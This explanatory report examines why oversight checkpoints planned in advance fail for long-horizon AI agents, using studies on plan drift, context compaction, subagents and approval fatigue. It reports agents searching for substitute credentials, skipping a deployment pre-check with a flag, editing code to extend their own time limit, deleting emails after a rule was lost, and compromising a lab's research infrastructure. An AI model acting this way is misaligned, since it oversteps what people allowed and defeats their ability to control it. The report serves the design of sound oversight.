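# Why oversight checkpoints planned in advance fail for long-horizon autonomous agents

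## What is an oversight checkpoint, and what makes one meaningful?

An oversight checkpoint is a point in an AI agent's work where a reviewer examines what the agent has done, or is about to do, and can approve it, correct it or stop it. People who give agents long tasks often choose these points before the work starts. They might require the agent to ask before it deletes anything, or to wait for approval once its tests pass. To plan a checkpoint, they have to guess how the task will go, and long tasks often go differently. Whether the checkpoint still works then depends on what triggers it and on what the reviewer can see and do at that point.

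### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

An agent is an AI system, built around a language model, that uses tools to pursue one task over many steps without being instructed at each one, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agent Codex, reports that these independent runs last from minutes to hours.

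An agent's model only writes text. A surrounding program, the scaffold, gives it a list of available tools, and the model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request for a single action such as reading a file, running a command, or sending an email. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model keeps writing calls until it declares the task done or something stops it. The actions and their results form the trajectory. Nobody writes the trajectory in advance, because each call depends on what the earlier ones returned.

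Because the scaffold executes the calls, it can also hold one back. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook on building these systems, describes this procedure as pause, notify, resume. The scaffold saves the trajectory so far and sends the proposed call to a reviewer without executing it. The reviewer's answer then enters the trajectory much as a tool result would. If the reviewer approves, the scaffold runs the call; otherwise, the model receives the refusal and has to try something else. A checkpoint is an approval gate if the agent cannot continue until the reviewer approves.

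Pausing an agent doesn't help much if the reviewer sees too little information to judge the request. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes sending the reviewer the intended action, the rule that triggered the stop and the agent's reasoning about whether the action is permissible. That is probably enough for a simple request, but the message omits the agent's trajectory, so a reviewer who wonders how the agent arrived at the request must either trust the agent's account or read the log.

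### The kinds of planned checkpoint

Suppose a small company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one and then shut the old one down. This job could include every common kind of planned checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | What triggers it | Example in the database job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-action permission prompt | Every tool call, or every call outside a short list of harmless ones | The agent waits for a click before each command |
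| Action-class gate | A kind of action, wherever in the task it occurs | An engineer must approve any deletion of records |
| Stage gate | A step of the expected plan | After a trial copy succeeds, an engineer approves the real move |
| Plan approval | The agent's proposal, before it acts at all | An engineer reads a seven-step plan and accepts it |
| Time or spending limit | A quantity running out | The agent stops after four hours, or after $200 of computing |
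| Review at the end | The agent's report that it has finished | An engineer inspects the new database before customers use it |

Checkpoints differ in how much someone has to foresee. To set a stage gate, someone has to predict the steps and their order. An action-class gate requires only a list of dangerous kinds of action, which is easier to write without knowing which steps the agent will take. Permission prompts require almost no foresight, but they interrupt people often, and people may stop reading them. A limit on time or money takes effect regardless of what the agent is doing, and it is a checkpoint only if someone then looks at the work.

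Unlike the other checkpoints, a review at the end may come too late to undo what the agent has done. The engineer can reject the finished database, but if the agent has already shut down the old one and wiped its disks, there may be nothing to go back to.

### When should the agent ask?

An escalation rule combines several triggers and leaves part of the decision to the agent, which goes ahead by default and hands a choice to a person when certain conditions hold. Roitman's version, from June 2026, has three conditions, any one of which is enough. The agent escalates if:

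- its estimated probability of success is below a set threshold;
- the action is on a list of irreversible actions; or
- the cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own authority.

The first condition needs a numerical threshold, and *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives one. Let *c*ₗ be the loss from taking up a person's time when the agent asks, and *c*_w the larger loss from a wrong action. If the agent is right with probability *p*, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *c*_w if it acts and *c*ₗ if it asks. Asking therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*_w. If a review takes five minutes and a mistake takes a hundred minutes to repair, the threshold is 0.95. If the repair takes a thousand minutes, it is 0.995. A company that sets one threshold for a whole task assumes, perhaps without noticing, that mistakes are about equally harmful throughout it.

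The agent's estimate also has to be accurate. Suppose it reports a 97 percent chance of success when its real success rate is 90 percent. With the threshold at 95 percent, it will act, which loses ten minutes on average, when asking would have taken five. *Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected loss rises with the size of this miscalibration.

Proposals also differ on what the agent should be confident about. Roitman uses the probability of success, while in *Act or Escalate?* the agent predicts what the person would prefer. An agent can be nearly certain that a command will work without knowing whether anyone wants it run. *Think Before You Act* makes real doubt about whether an action is permissible a separate trigger, alongside irreversible actions and actions that a rule forbids outright. For long tasks, using doubt about permissibility as a trigger seems better, because a capable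 agent's confidence that it can do something will tend to grow faster than its knowledge of what its principal would accept.

An irreversible action is one whose consequences nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or emailing every customer. For such an action, *c*_w in the cost formula is so large that the threshold approaches 1 and the agent should almost always ask. A list gets the same result without relying on the agent's estimate, but only if its author thought of the action. The spending condition is the simplest to enforce, though a limit on each purchase, unlike one on the running total, allows any number of small purchases.

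The cost formula treats every review as if it ended in the right decision. Once the agent asks for a review, the formula counts only the reviewer's time, so five minutes spent approving a disastrous command count the same as five minutes spent catching it. A company can use the formula to decide when a good review is worth the time it takes, but it needs another way to define a good review.

### A test of meaningful oversight

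In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. This matters partly because the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

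Causal power means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In the database job, an engineer would have only a pseudo-option if the agent could use a different command to make the same deletion after the engineer refused it.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what state it is in, which interventions are possible and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect, but an engineer who sees a request to delete the old customer table doesn't know enough if they can't tell whether the copy is complete.

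The third condition, self-control, is met when the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the reviewer has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. An engineer whose bonus depends on finishing by Friday may have the power, the facts and a clear head, and still approve a risky action. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same four conditions to the design of the reviewer's job. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more motivating work could make good intentions more likely.

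These conditions can be met to different degrees. Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep words like "sufficient" vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power, and they don't specify how much is enough for each. Their conditions are therefore more useful for comparing two checkpoints than for certifying one. The conditions also don't vary independently. Time pressure, for instance, first reduces a reviewer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, removes their power too, because the chance to intervene passes before they can act. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to a drone crash, than participants who had one. This is direct evidence of how overseers feel and only indirect evidence of how well they judge, but it is consistent with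 the idea that people who cannot change an outcome also become less aware of the facts.

The four conditions leave open when the review happens. Sterz and colleagues count reversing a faulty decision as oversight, which is reasonable for an admissions tool whose recommendations a committee can overrule. But an agent with access to live systems can do things that no committee can reverse. Oversight of agents therefore needs a fifth condition, that the review come before the consequential act, meaning the act whose harm nobody could easily undo.

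Strictly, the requirement of causal power already covers timing, since a reviewer has no power over a deletion that has already happened. A separate timing requirement is still useful because it makes late review harder to miss. A late reviewer can usually still halt the agent, order repairs and reject the result, and so looks effective despite being unable to prevent the one act that mattered.

A checkpoint gives meaningful oversight of an act if, before the act happens, the reviewer can change it, knows enough to judge it, is in a fit state to decide, and wants to prevent the harm. These conditions are hard to meet all at once. A reviewer who approves a plan can change anything in it but knows almost none of the facts that the work will turn up. By the final review, most of those facts are available, but the reviewer can no longer change much of what the agent has done.

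### How long the tasks have become

The gap between what a planner knows at the start and what the agent meets later should widen as tasks get longer, and they have become much longer. The usual measure is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

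METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks that are far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had warned in May that its older suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the current time horizon at about a human work week for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023.

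The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor applies to the newest figure, "a work week" of 40 hours could mean anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Equal multiples on this scale also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI systems than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

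A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long an agent runs. METR warns against confusing the two, because agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. At five times human speed, a 40-hour job takes eight hours. A manager who gave that job to a human contractor would have four evenings on which to ask about progress, but an agent could reach the same four points in the work in a single night.

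It may also fail, since the 50 percent figure means even odds of success at that length, and the odds vary by task. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The length of task a model can complete also doesn't show how good its judgment is. Newsroom America reports that one of the new tests required models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. This matters for any escalation rule that relies on the agent to recognize when it should stop, because recognizing that takes judgment.

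People still hand over long tasks. OpenAI sampled individual Codex users and found that by May 2026, 80.6 percent had made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2 percent for requests of more than one hour and 25.6 percent for more than eight hours. These are shares of users, not of requests, and a language model estimated the human times, which OpenAI calls directional rather than exact. Within OpenAI, the heaviest 1 percent of daily users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June. Each of them therefore had an average of more than two and a half agents running around the clock, and had to divide their attention among them.

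METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where every repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. It does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a long task, because many workers could split them up. Anyone who sets stage gates for a debugging job in advance has to decide where to put them before the later faults have been found.

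## What happens to a planned checkpoint when the task leaves its expected path?

An agent diverges when it leaves the path that people assumed in setting its checkpoints. Divergence is not always a mistake. An agent that drops a failing method for a better one has diverged, and its owner may be glad, but whoever wrote the checkpoints had the failing method in mind. Some checkpoints still work after the agent diverges, while others stop working without anyone noticing.

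### A constructed example

This example is invented, but each step is ordinary database work. The small company from the previous section gives its agent a weekend to move the customer database. The engineer in charge expects the agent to copy the records, switch the company's services to the new database and delete the old data. She sets three stage gates. After the copy, she will compare the number of records in the two databases. Before the switch, she will decide whether the new database is ready for customers. Before the deletion, she will confirm that the company no longer needs to be able to switch back to the old database.

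On Friday night the copying tool fails on the largest table, then fails again on two retries. The agent turns to continuous replication, which takes a snapshot of the old database and then forwards every later change to the new one within seconds. This is a sensible choice, arguably better than the original plan, because the website can stay open. But replication has no end and needs no switch-over. Since both databases hold the same records, the agent can move the company's services one at a time: the search page at 2 a.m. on Saturday, customer accounts at 4, orders at 6, and billing at 9.

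At the gate after the copy, the engineer now has to answer an irrelevant question. The agent treats the snapshot as the copy and sends her the two record counts, which match, so she approves. The step most likely to go wrong is now the replication of later changes, and matching counts at the time of the snapshot don't show whether that works correctly.

The gate before the switch-over never fires. Each move is a small change of configuration, and none of them is "the switch-over".

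The checkpoint before the deletion triggers on Sunday afternoon, which is too late. The engineer meant it to preserve the option of returning to the old database, but replication runs only from the old database to the new one. Every order since 6 a.m. on Saturday exists only in the new database. If she refuses the deletion, she keeps an old database that lacks a day and a half of orders.

Nobody disobeyed an instruction here, and the log contains two approvals. A more thoughtful agent might have realized that the engineer cared about customers relying on the new database, and stopped to ask before 2 a.m. The checkpoint would then have worked, but only because the agent had inferred its purpose.

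### Replanning after a failure

When the copying tool failed, the agent could also have kept its plan and patched it, for example by splitting the large table into pieces. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) models this choice. After a disruption, an agent can repair the old plan, make a new one, or take an outside option such as handing the problem to a person. A new plan achieves the best result still available, but it differs from the old one by δ × *n*, where *n* is the number of steps remaining and δ is the share of them that changes. The paper describes δ as typically large. It cites one earlier experiment in which replanning replaced most of the plan, and another in which replanning changed six to nine slots of an itinerary while a repair changed one or two.

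Suppose ten steps remain, with three stage gates spread evenly over them, and replanning changes six of the steps. On average, nearly two of the gates lose the step they depended on. The model penalizes distance from the old plan partly because human overseers may have approved that plan. An agent that weighs only its own time and the quality of the result will replan more often than its overseers would want.

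Agents also deviate from plans that have not failed. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, running four different models. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a four-phase plan, which nothing enforces: find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The study scored each trajectory on the share of planned phases that occurred, whether they occurred in the right order, and whether the agent added its own phases. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproducing test, so a stage gate placed after that test would not have triggered in most of its runs. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no phases but often skipped planned ones or did them in the wrong order. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced the violations, which suggests that some of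 them occurred because the agent lost track of the plan, not because it found a better one.

Newer models keep to their plans better, even on much longer jobs. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build browser games from an empty folder, with median build times of 2.6 to 7.9 hours depending on the model. They split each run into quarters, sampled operations from each quarter, and had a language model judge whether every sampled operation followed the agent's initial plan. On the largest tasks, GPT-6 Astra followed its plan throughout. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for the first half, but its adherence fell to 96.2 percent in the third quarter and 91.4 percent in the last.

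Nearly all of this off-plan work still served the goal. Typically, someone had approved extra scope after the agent wrote its plan, so Bai and colleagues call it adaptation rather than drift. That seems right, but a stage gate fails just as easily when the adaptation is good as when it is bad. GPT-6.1 Sol also left its plan most often at the end of a task, which is when the irreversible steps come in jobs like the database move. Its median run on a large task took 1,645 model calls. If the share in the sampled calls holds for all calls, about 35 calls in the last quarter of that run followed no step of the original plan.

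For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 reports of failed delegation from Reddit. In 11.5 percent of them, the agent departed from the expected course, often a plan the user had approved. The researchers paraphrased one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The 11.5 percent is a share of complaints, not of tasks, and such shares are a poor guide to frequency because they did not correlate with how often 73 experienced users said they had met each failure. The trend is more informative. Failures to follow plans and instructions fell from 31.4 percent of the reports in January 2025 to 20.7 percent in June 2026, which is consistent with the better plan-following that Bai and colleagues observed.

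### Substitute actions that no rule lists

An agent that cannot do something one way will often look for another, and may find one that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives several examples adapted from the company's internal log of incidents:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.
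- An agent met an authentication error partway through a task. It did not ask for permission, but searched configuration files and environment variables for other credentials it could use.
- A deployment command failed an automatic pre-check. The agent ran it again with a flag that skipped the check.

An action-class gate on deletions would have caught the command to delete the branches but missed the search for credentials. That search involved only read and search actions, which are standard examples of harmless actions and are both on Anthropic's own list of tools that need no approval. In the deployment case, the pre-check was itself a planned checkpoint, and the agent substituted the same command with the pre-check turned off.

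Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeager agents that, in trying to solve the user's problem, take more initiative than the user would have approved. The company built an automated reviewer to block these actions. The incidents show that substitution happens in ordinary work, but the post doesn't give the rate at which agents attempt it, and its test set of real cases contains only 52.

The same thing could happen in the database job. Suppose the engineer had added an action-class gate on any deletion. On Saturday, replication logs fill the old server's disk. The agent may not delete the backups without approval, so it cuts the server's backup retention period from thirty days to one. That night the server's routine cleanup removes the backups. The gate never fires because the agent never issues a delete command. The engineer could add the retention setting to her list, but she would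 also need to think of overwriting a file, moving it to a disk that someone is about to wipe, and discarding the key to encrypted records.

### Instructions that fade or disappear

Some checkpoints exist only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "don't delete anything until I confirm". The scaffold doesn't enforce them, so they work only while that sentence is in the model's context window (the limited amount of text it can process at once) and influences its behavior strongly enough. Either condition can fail on a long task. When a trajectory nears the context limit, most scaffolds use a model to summarize the work so far and then replace the original text with the summary, a process called compaction.

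Agents rarely forget what they are making. Bai and colleagues found that between 96 and 100 percent of the sampled operations still served the task in the game-building runs, whose contexts were compacted several times. The few real violations were of instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when told only to plan. Excluding these violations raises the score of one model, Kimi K3, from 96.1 to 99.3 percent. But checkpoints depend on this kind of instruction, and an agent that starts coding when told only to plan has bypassed a plan-approval gate.

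Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same split in what summaries leave out. In one test, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth dropped 1.93, even though the prompt explicitly asked the model to keep constraints. Losses per summary ranged from 0.51 rules for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2 percent of users' instructions about what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone.

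The proposed explanation is that an agent can recover the goal and its progress by rereading its own files, while a rule about conduct may exist only in the conversation. These losses come from a single compaction. If each later compaction removed the same share of what remained, only about a quarter of the original instructions on how to work would be left after three compactions.

When compaction drops a rule from an agent's context, the agent does not always break it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". They modeled the test on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message that authorized no deletions told it to continue, and it deleted emails in 30 of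 the 100. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, a little more than a third. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

Chen (2026) obtained a similar figure in *Governance Decay* with different models and tasks. In 81 episodes after compaction, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 40 percent of those it had omitted. Across seven models, no agent broke a rule while the full text was in view, but 30 percent of episodes ended in a violation after compaction. Violations increased most for rules specific to one organization. Violations of a $100 spending limit rose by 43 percentage points, while attempts to destroy a production database rose by only 14, probably because the models had already been trained to avoid that. Chen set the summaries to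 be very short, which makes these rates higher than longer summaries would produce.

These studies differ on how much a summary loses. Wang and colleagues found that only 17 percent of the constraints they planted survived, while Salle and colleagues found that 81 percent survived in real sessions. The difference is probably because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models and, in two of their three settings, planted the constraints in long histories assembled from unrelated conversations. The real sessions are a better guide to ordinary coding work, although summaries of them still dropped about one in three instructions on how to work.

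Agents can also stop following a rule that is still in their context. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and a series of twelve requests, with comments in the code that argued against the rule. In one test, the rule favored speed over security. GPT-5 mini went from no violations at the start to violations in all ten runs by the ninth request, while Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever broke the same rule. An engineer who sees an agent obey in the first hour may therefore learn little about how it will behave hours later. A review at the end is not a good remedy either. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift builds up from actions that each look plausible, and a final check may find it only after the agent has done a great deal of work.

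The effect of compaction depends on where the rule is stored. In Chen's tests, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the scaffold preserves, but it increased them by 50 points when the same rule came from the user in conversation. A gate that the scaffold enforces is even more reliable, because the agent doesn't have to remember it.

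### Work handed to subagents

On a large job, an agent may start subagents and give each one part of the work and a fresh context. The agents that built browser games split the median build into 7 to 25 sub-tasks, depending on the model. According to Anthropic, a subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so every delegated task looks as if the user had fully authorized it.

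In the database job, the main agent might tell a subagent to point the billing system at the new database and confirm that invoices load. This instruction is clear and complete for its purpose, but it omits the switch-over gate because the main agent does not regard this one change as the switch-over. The subagent never saw the engineer's original request, so it doesn't know about a gate that exists only in the main agent's instructions. A gate on live configuration changes would still apply if a scaffold shared by both agents enforced it.

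An agent that takes over another agent's work can also adopt its drift from the assigned goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used a stock-trading simulation in which agents had to maximize profit while messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. All the newer models they tested kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when the models continued a record left by GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several drifted too. Across all the settings, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. If the effect carries over to checkpoints, an agent that continues a record in which another agent passed a checkpoint without asking may treat that as normal. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the models in the study are no longer the strongest.

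Delegation also makes divergence harder for a person to find. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Only 0.6 percent of the complaints Mittal and colleagues collected concerned delegation beyond what the user had authorized, but users who never read what their agent tells its subagents are unlikely to notice such delegation.

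### Changes in the environment

A task can leave its expected path even when the agent does exactly what it said it would. Suppose the copying tool works after all. On Friday evening the record counts match, and the engineer approves the copy. On Saturday morning a colleague who has not heard about the move imports 3,000 new customers into the old database. On Sunday the engineer approves the switch-over, relying on Friday's count, and the 3,000 customers are missing from the company's live records. Both gates came at the right step and in the right order, but the import had made Friday's count out of date.

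A much larger change of this kind actually happened at OpenAI in 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training jobs, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that training activity fell sharply while teams reorganized their work. A plan approved on July 19, including any checkpoints in it, would have been written for an environment that no longer existed two days later.

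There is little evidence on how agents handle such changes. Only 35 of the 6,623 reports fall into Mittal and colleagues' category for agents that keep to a plan after events have invalidated it. The failure may be rare, or users who see the damage may not trace it back to a change they never heard about. Either way, more ways to stop the agent would not have helped the engineer. She could have paused it at any moment on Saturday, but as Passi and Singh argue, being able to pause an agent doesn't help someone who cannot tell when to do it.

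### Why nobody can list every contingency

The engineer could not realistically have written a gate for every path the job might take. She could have written one for the case in which the copying tool fails, and another for services that move one at a time. But a job with only ten steps, each of which can go in three ways, has 59,049 possible paths, and a real agent has far more than three options at each step.

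Economists and legal scholars have studied the same difficulty in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start with the ideal of a complete contingent contract, which would specify what an agent, human or artificial, receives for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly with the person it works for, but nobody can write one, even for a simple deal. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the idea to reward functions, the formulas that score a learning system's performance, and conclude that errors in them are routine and largely unavoidable.

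Their reasons also apply to a list of checkpoints. People fail to imagine some contingencies, as the engineer failed to imagine the backup setting. They leave out others because working through them takes more effort than it seems worth. The engineer knew that copying tools sometimes fail, but planning for every failure would have taken longer than the move. Some conditions are also too vague or too hard to verify for anyone to enforce. A scaffold can detect a delete command, but it can't easily recognize "the point at which customers begin to depend on the new database."

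Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps with law, custom and common sense. A contractor who found the copying tool broken would probably guess what the gate before the switch-over was for, and call the engineer before moving the first service. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to fill gaps in the same way. Today's agents can often do this while they still have the instruction, but the studies of compaction show that instructions about how to work are the ones they are most likely to lose.

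Leaving a contract incomplete can also be the better choice when the parties expect to learn more later. They may write a short agreement now and plan to renegotiate it. Something similar already happens with agents, mostly without a plan. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. Task length is again measured in human working time, and OpenAI does not separate interventions at planned checkpoints from those researchers made on the spot. Many may have been ordinary corrections. Still, the initial instructions had not been enough for most of these successful tasks.

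### How far each gate depends on the path

Since nobody can list every path, it matters how much each kind of gate assumes about the path.

| Gate, from most to least dependent on the path | What has to hold for it to work | What defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage gate | The agent performs the named step, as a single step and in the expected order | The step disappears, breaks into parts or loses its purpose |
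| Plan approval | The agent carries out the plan it proposed | The agent replans, and the approval covers steps it no longer takes |
| Action-class gate | The harm comes through a kind of action on the list | An unlisted action has the same effect |
| Limit on access, time or spending | Something the agent cannot alter enforces the limit | The agent finds another way in, changes the limit or does harm within it |

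This ranking is based more on reasoning than on measurement, because none of the studies above tried different kinds of gate on the same tasks and counted which ones fired.

While the plan holds, stage gates have the advantage of giving the reviewer a definite question when the answer matters and the evidence is at hand. One risk of plan approval is that the agent, or a reviewer reading the log, may treat an old approval as covering the new plan.

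Action-class gates still work after the agent replans. A gate on deletion, for example, applies whether the agent copies the records or replicates them. In the database job, a gate on switching a live service to a different database would have triggered at 2 a.m. on Saturday, before the first service moved. But the engineer had no obvious reason to write one, because her plan already contained a gate for that purpose.

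Limits depend least on the agent following the expected path. If the agent has no credentials for the billing system, it has to stop and ask, whichever method it is using and whichever subagent gets there. But an access limit fails if the agent can find other credentials, and the agent in Anthropic's log went looking for some after it hit an authentication error. Time limits have the same weakness. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit that is only a sentence in the instructions is weaker still, because it can be lost, as Chen's $100 spending rule was when the summaries dropped it.

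Even a limit the agent cannot change may stop it at an awkward moment. Suppose the engineer had allowed four hours of work, starting at 11 p.m. on Friday. The limit would have stopped the agent at 3 a.m., with the search page on the new database and everything else on the old one. The engineer would have woken to a request for more time, with no sign in it that the plan had changed.

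## Do people still judge when a checkpoint asks them to?

A checkpoint can stop the agent at the right moment and still fail because the reviewer clicks "approve" without judging the request. Approving an agent's actions is repetitive and nearly all of them are harmless, so people who do it for long enough tend to stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

### One dangerous command among many routine ones

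Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports the most direct test of approval fatigue. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers to use Claude Code, its coding agent, in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

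Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The lower rate is more relevant to long tasks, which can easily produce that many prompts.

With this many testers, chance would shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The cause of the decline is less certain. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the people who saw it early were not the same people who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show it. If the testers who clicked fastest also reached 50 prompts most often, the late group would contain a larger share of careless people, even if nobody's attention had faded.

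The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with a live database. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so some of the 143 may have refused for reasons unrelated to the danger.

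Anthropic published the study to support a product decision, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated it. The software developer Simon Willison still found this part convincing. Willison (2026) wrote in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that "confirmation fatigue is real". He asked for independent confirmation of a different claim, that the automated reviewer resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

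### Approval rates in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove they are inattentive, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve the same share if 97 percent of the commands were safe. The experiment avoids this ambiguity because it included commands that testers should always have refused, and they approved 86 percent of them. If paid testers resemble ordinary users, people approve dangerous commands slightly less often than routine ones, but the difference is far too small for anyone to rely on the prompts.

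In March, Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93 percent. The increase by August may have causes other than users becoming less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated reviewer in March, so the people still answering prompts in August may have been a different group. The agent may also have been proposing fewer bad commands.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which is almost as broad as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

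*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. Because these are all reports of failures, they can't show how risky automatic approval is. They suggest the two problems are connected, since people have less reason to keep answering prompts they can't interpret.

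Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). How closely participants examined an agent's requests depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button goes against this advice, since it can turn a single approval given out of fatigue into a standing permission.

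*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether it helps to have people set the rules in advance, while they are fresh. People without professional software backgrounds wrote plain-language rules about consequences such as spending, sending and deleting, which are in effect action-class gates. The study had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. The written rules blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or an automated reviewer, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. A rule can allow an action, block it or tell the agent to ask, and asking returns the decision to the same person at a busier moment. An action-class gate may therefore trigger reliably after the agent has changed its plan and still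 prevent very little.

### Why plans get more scrutiny

According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests.

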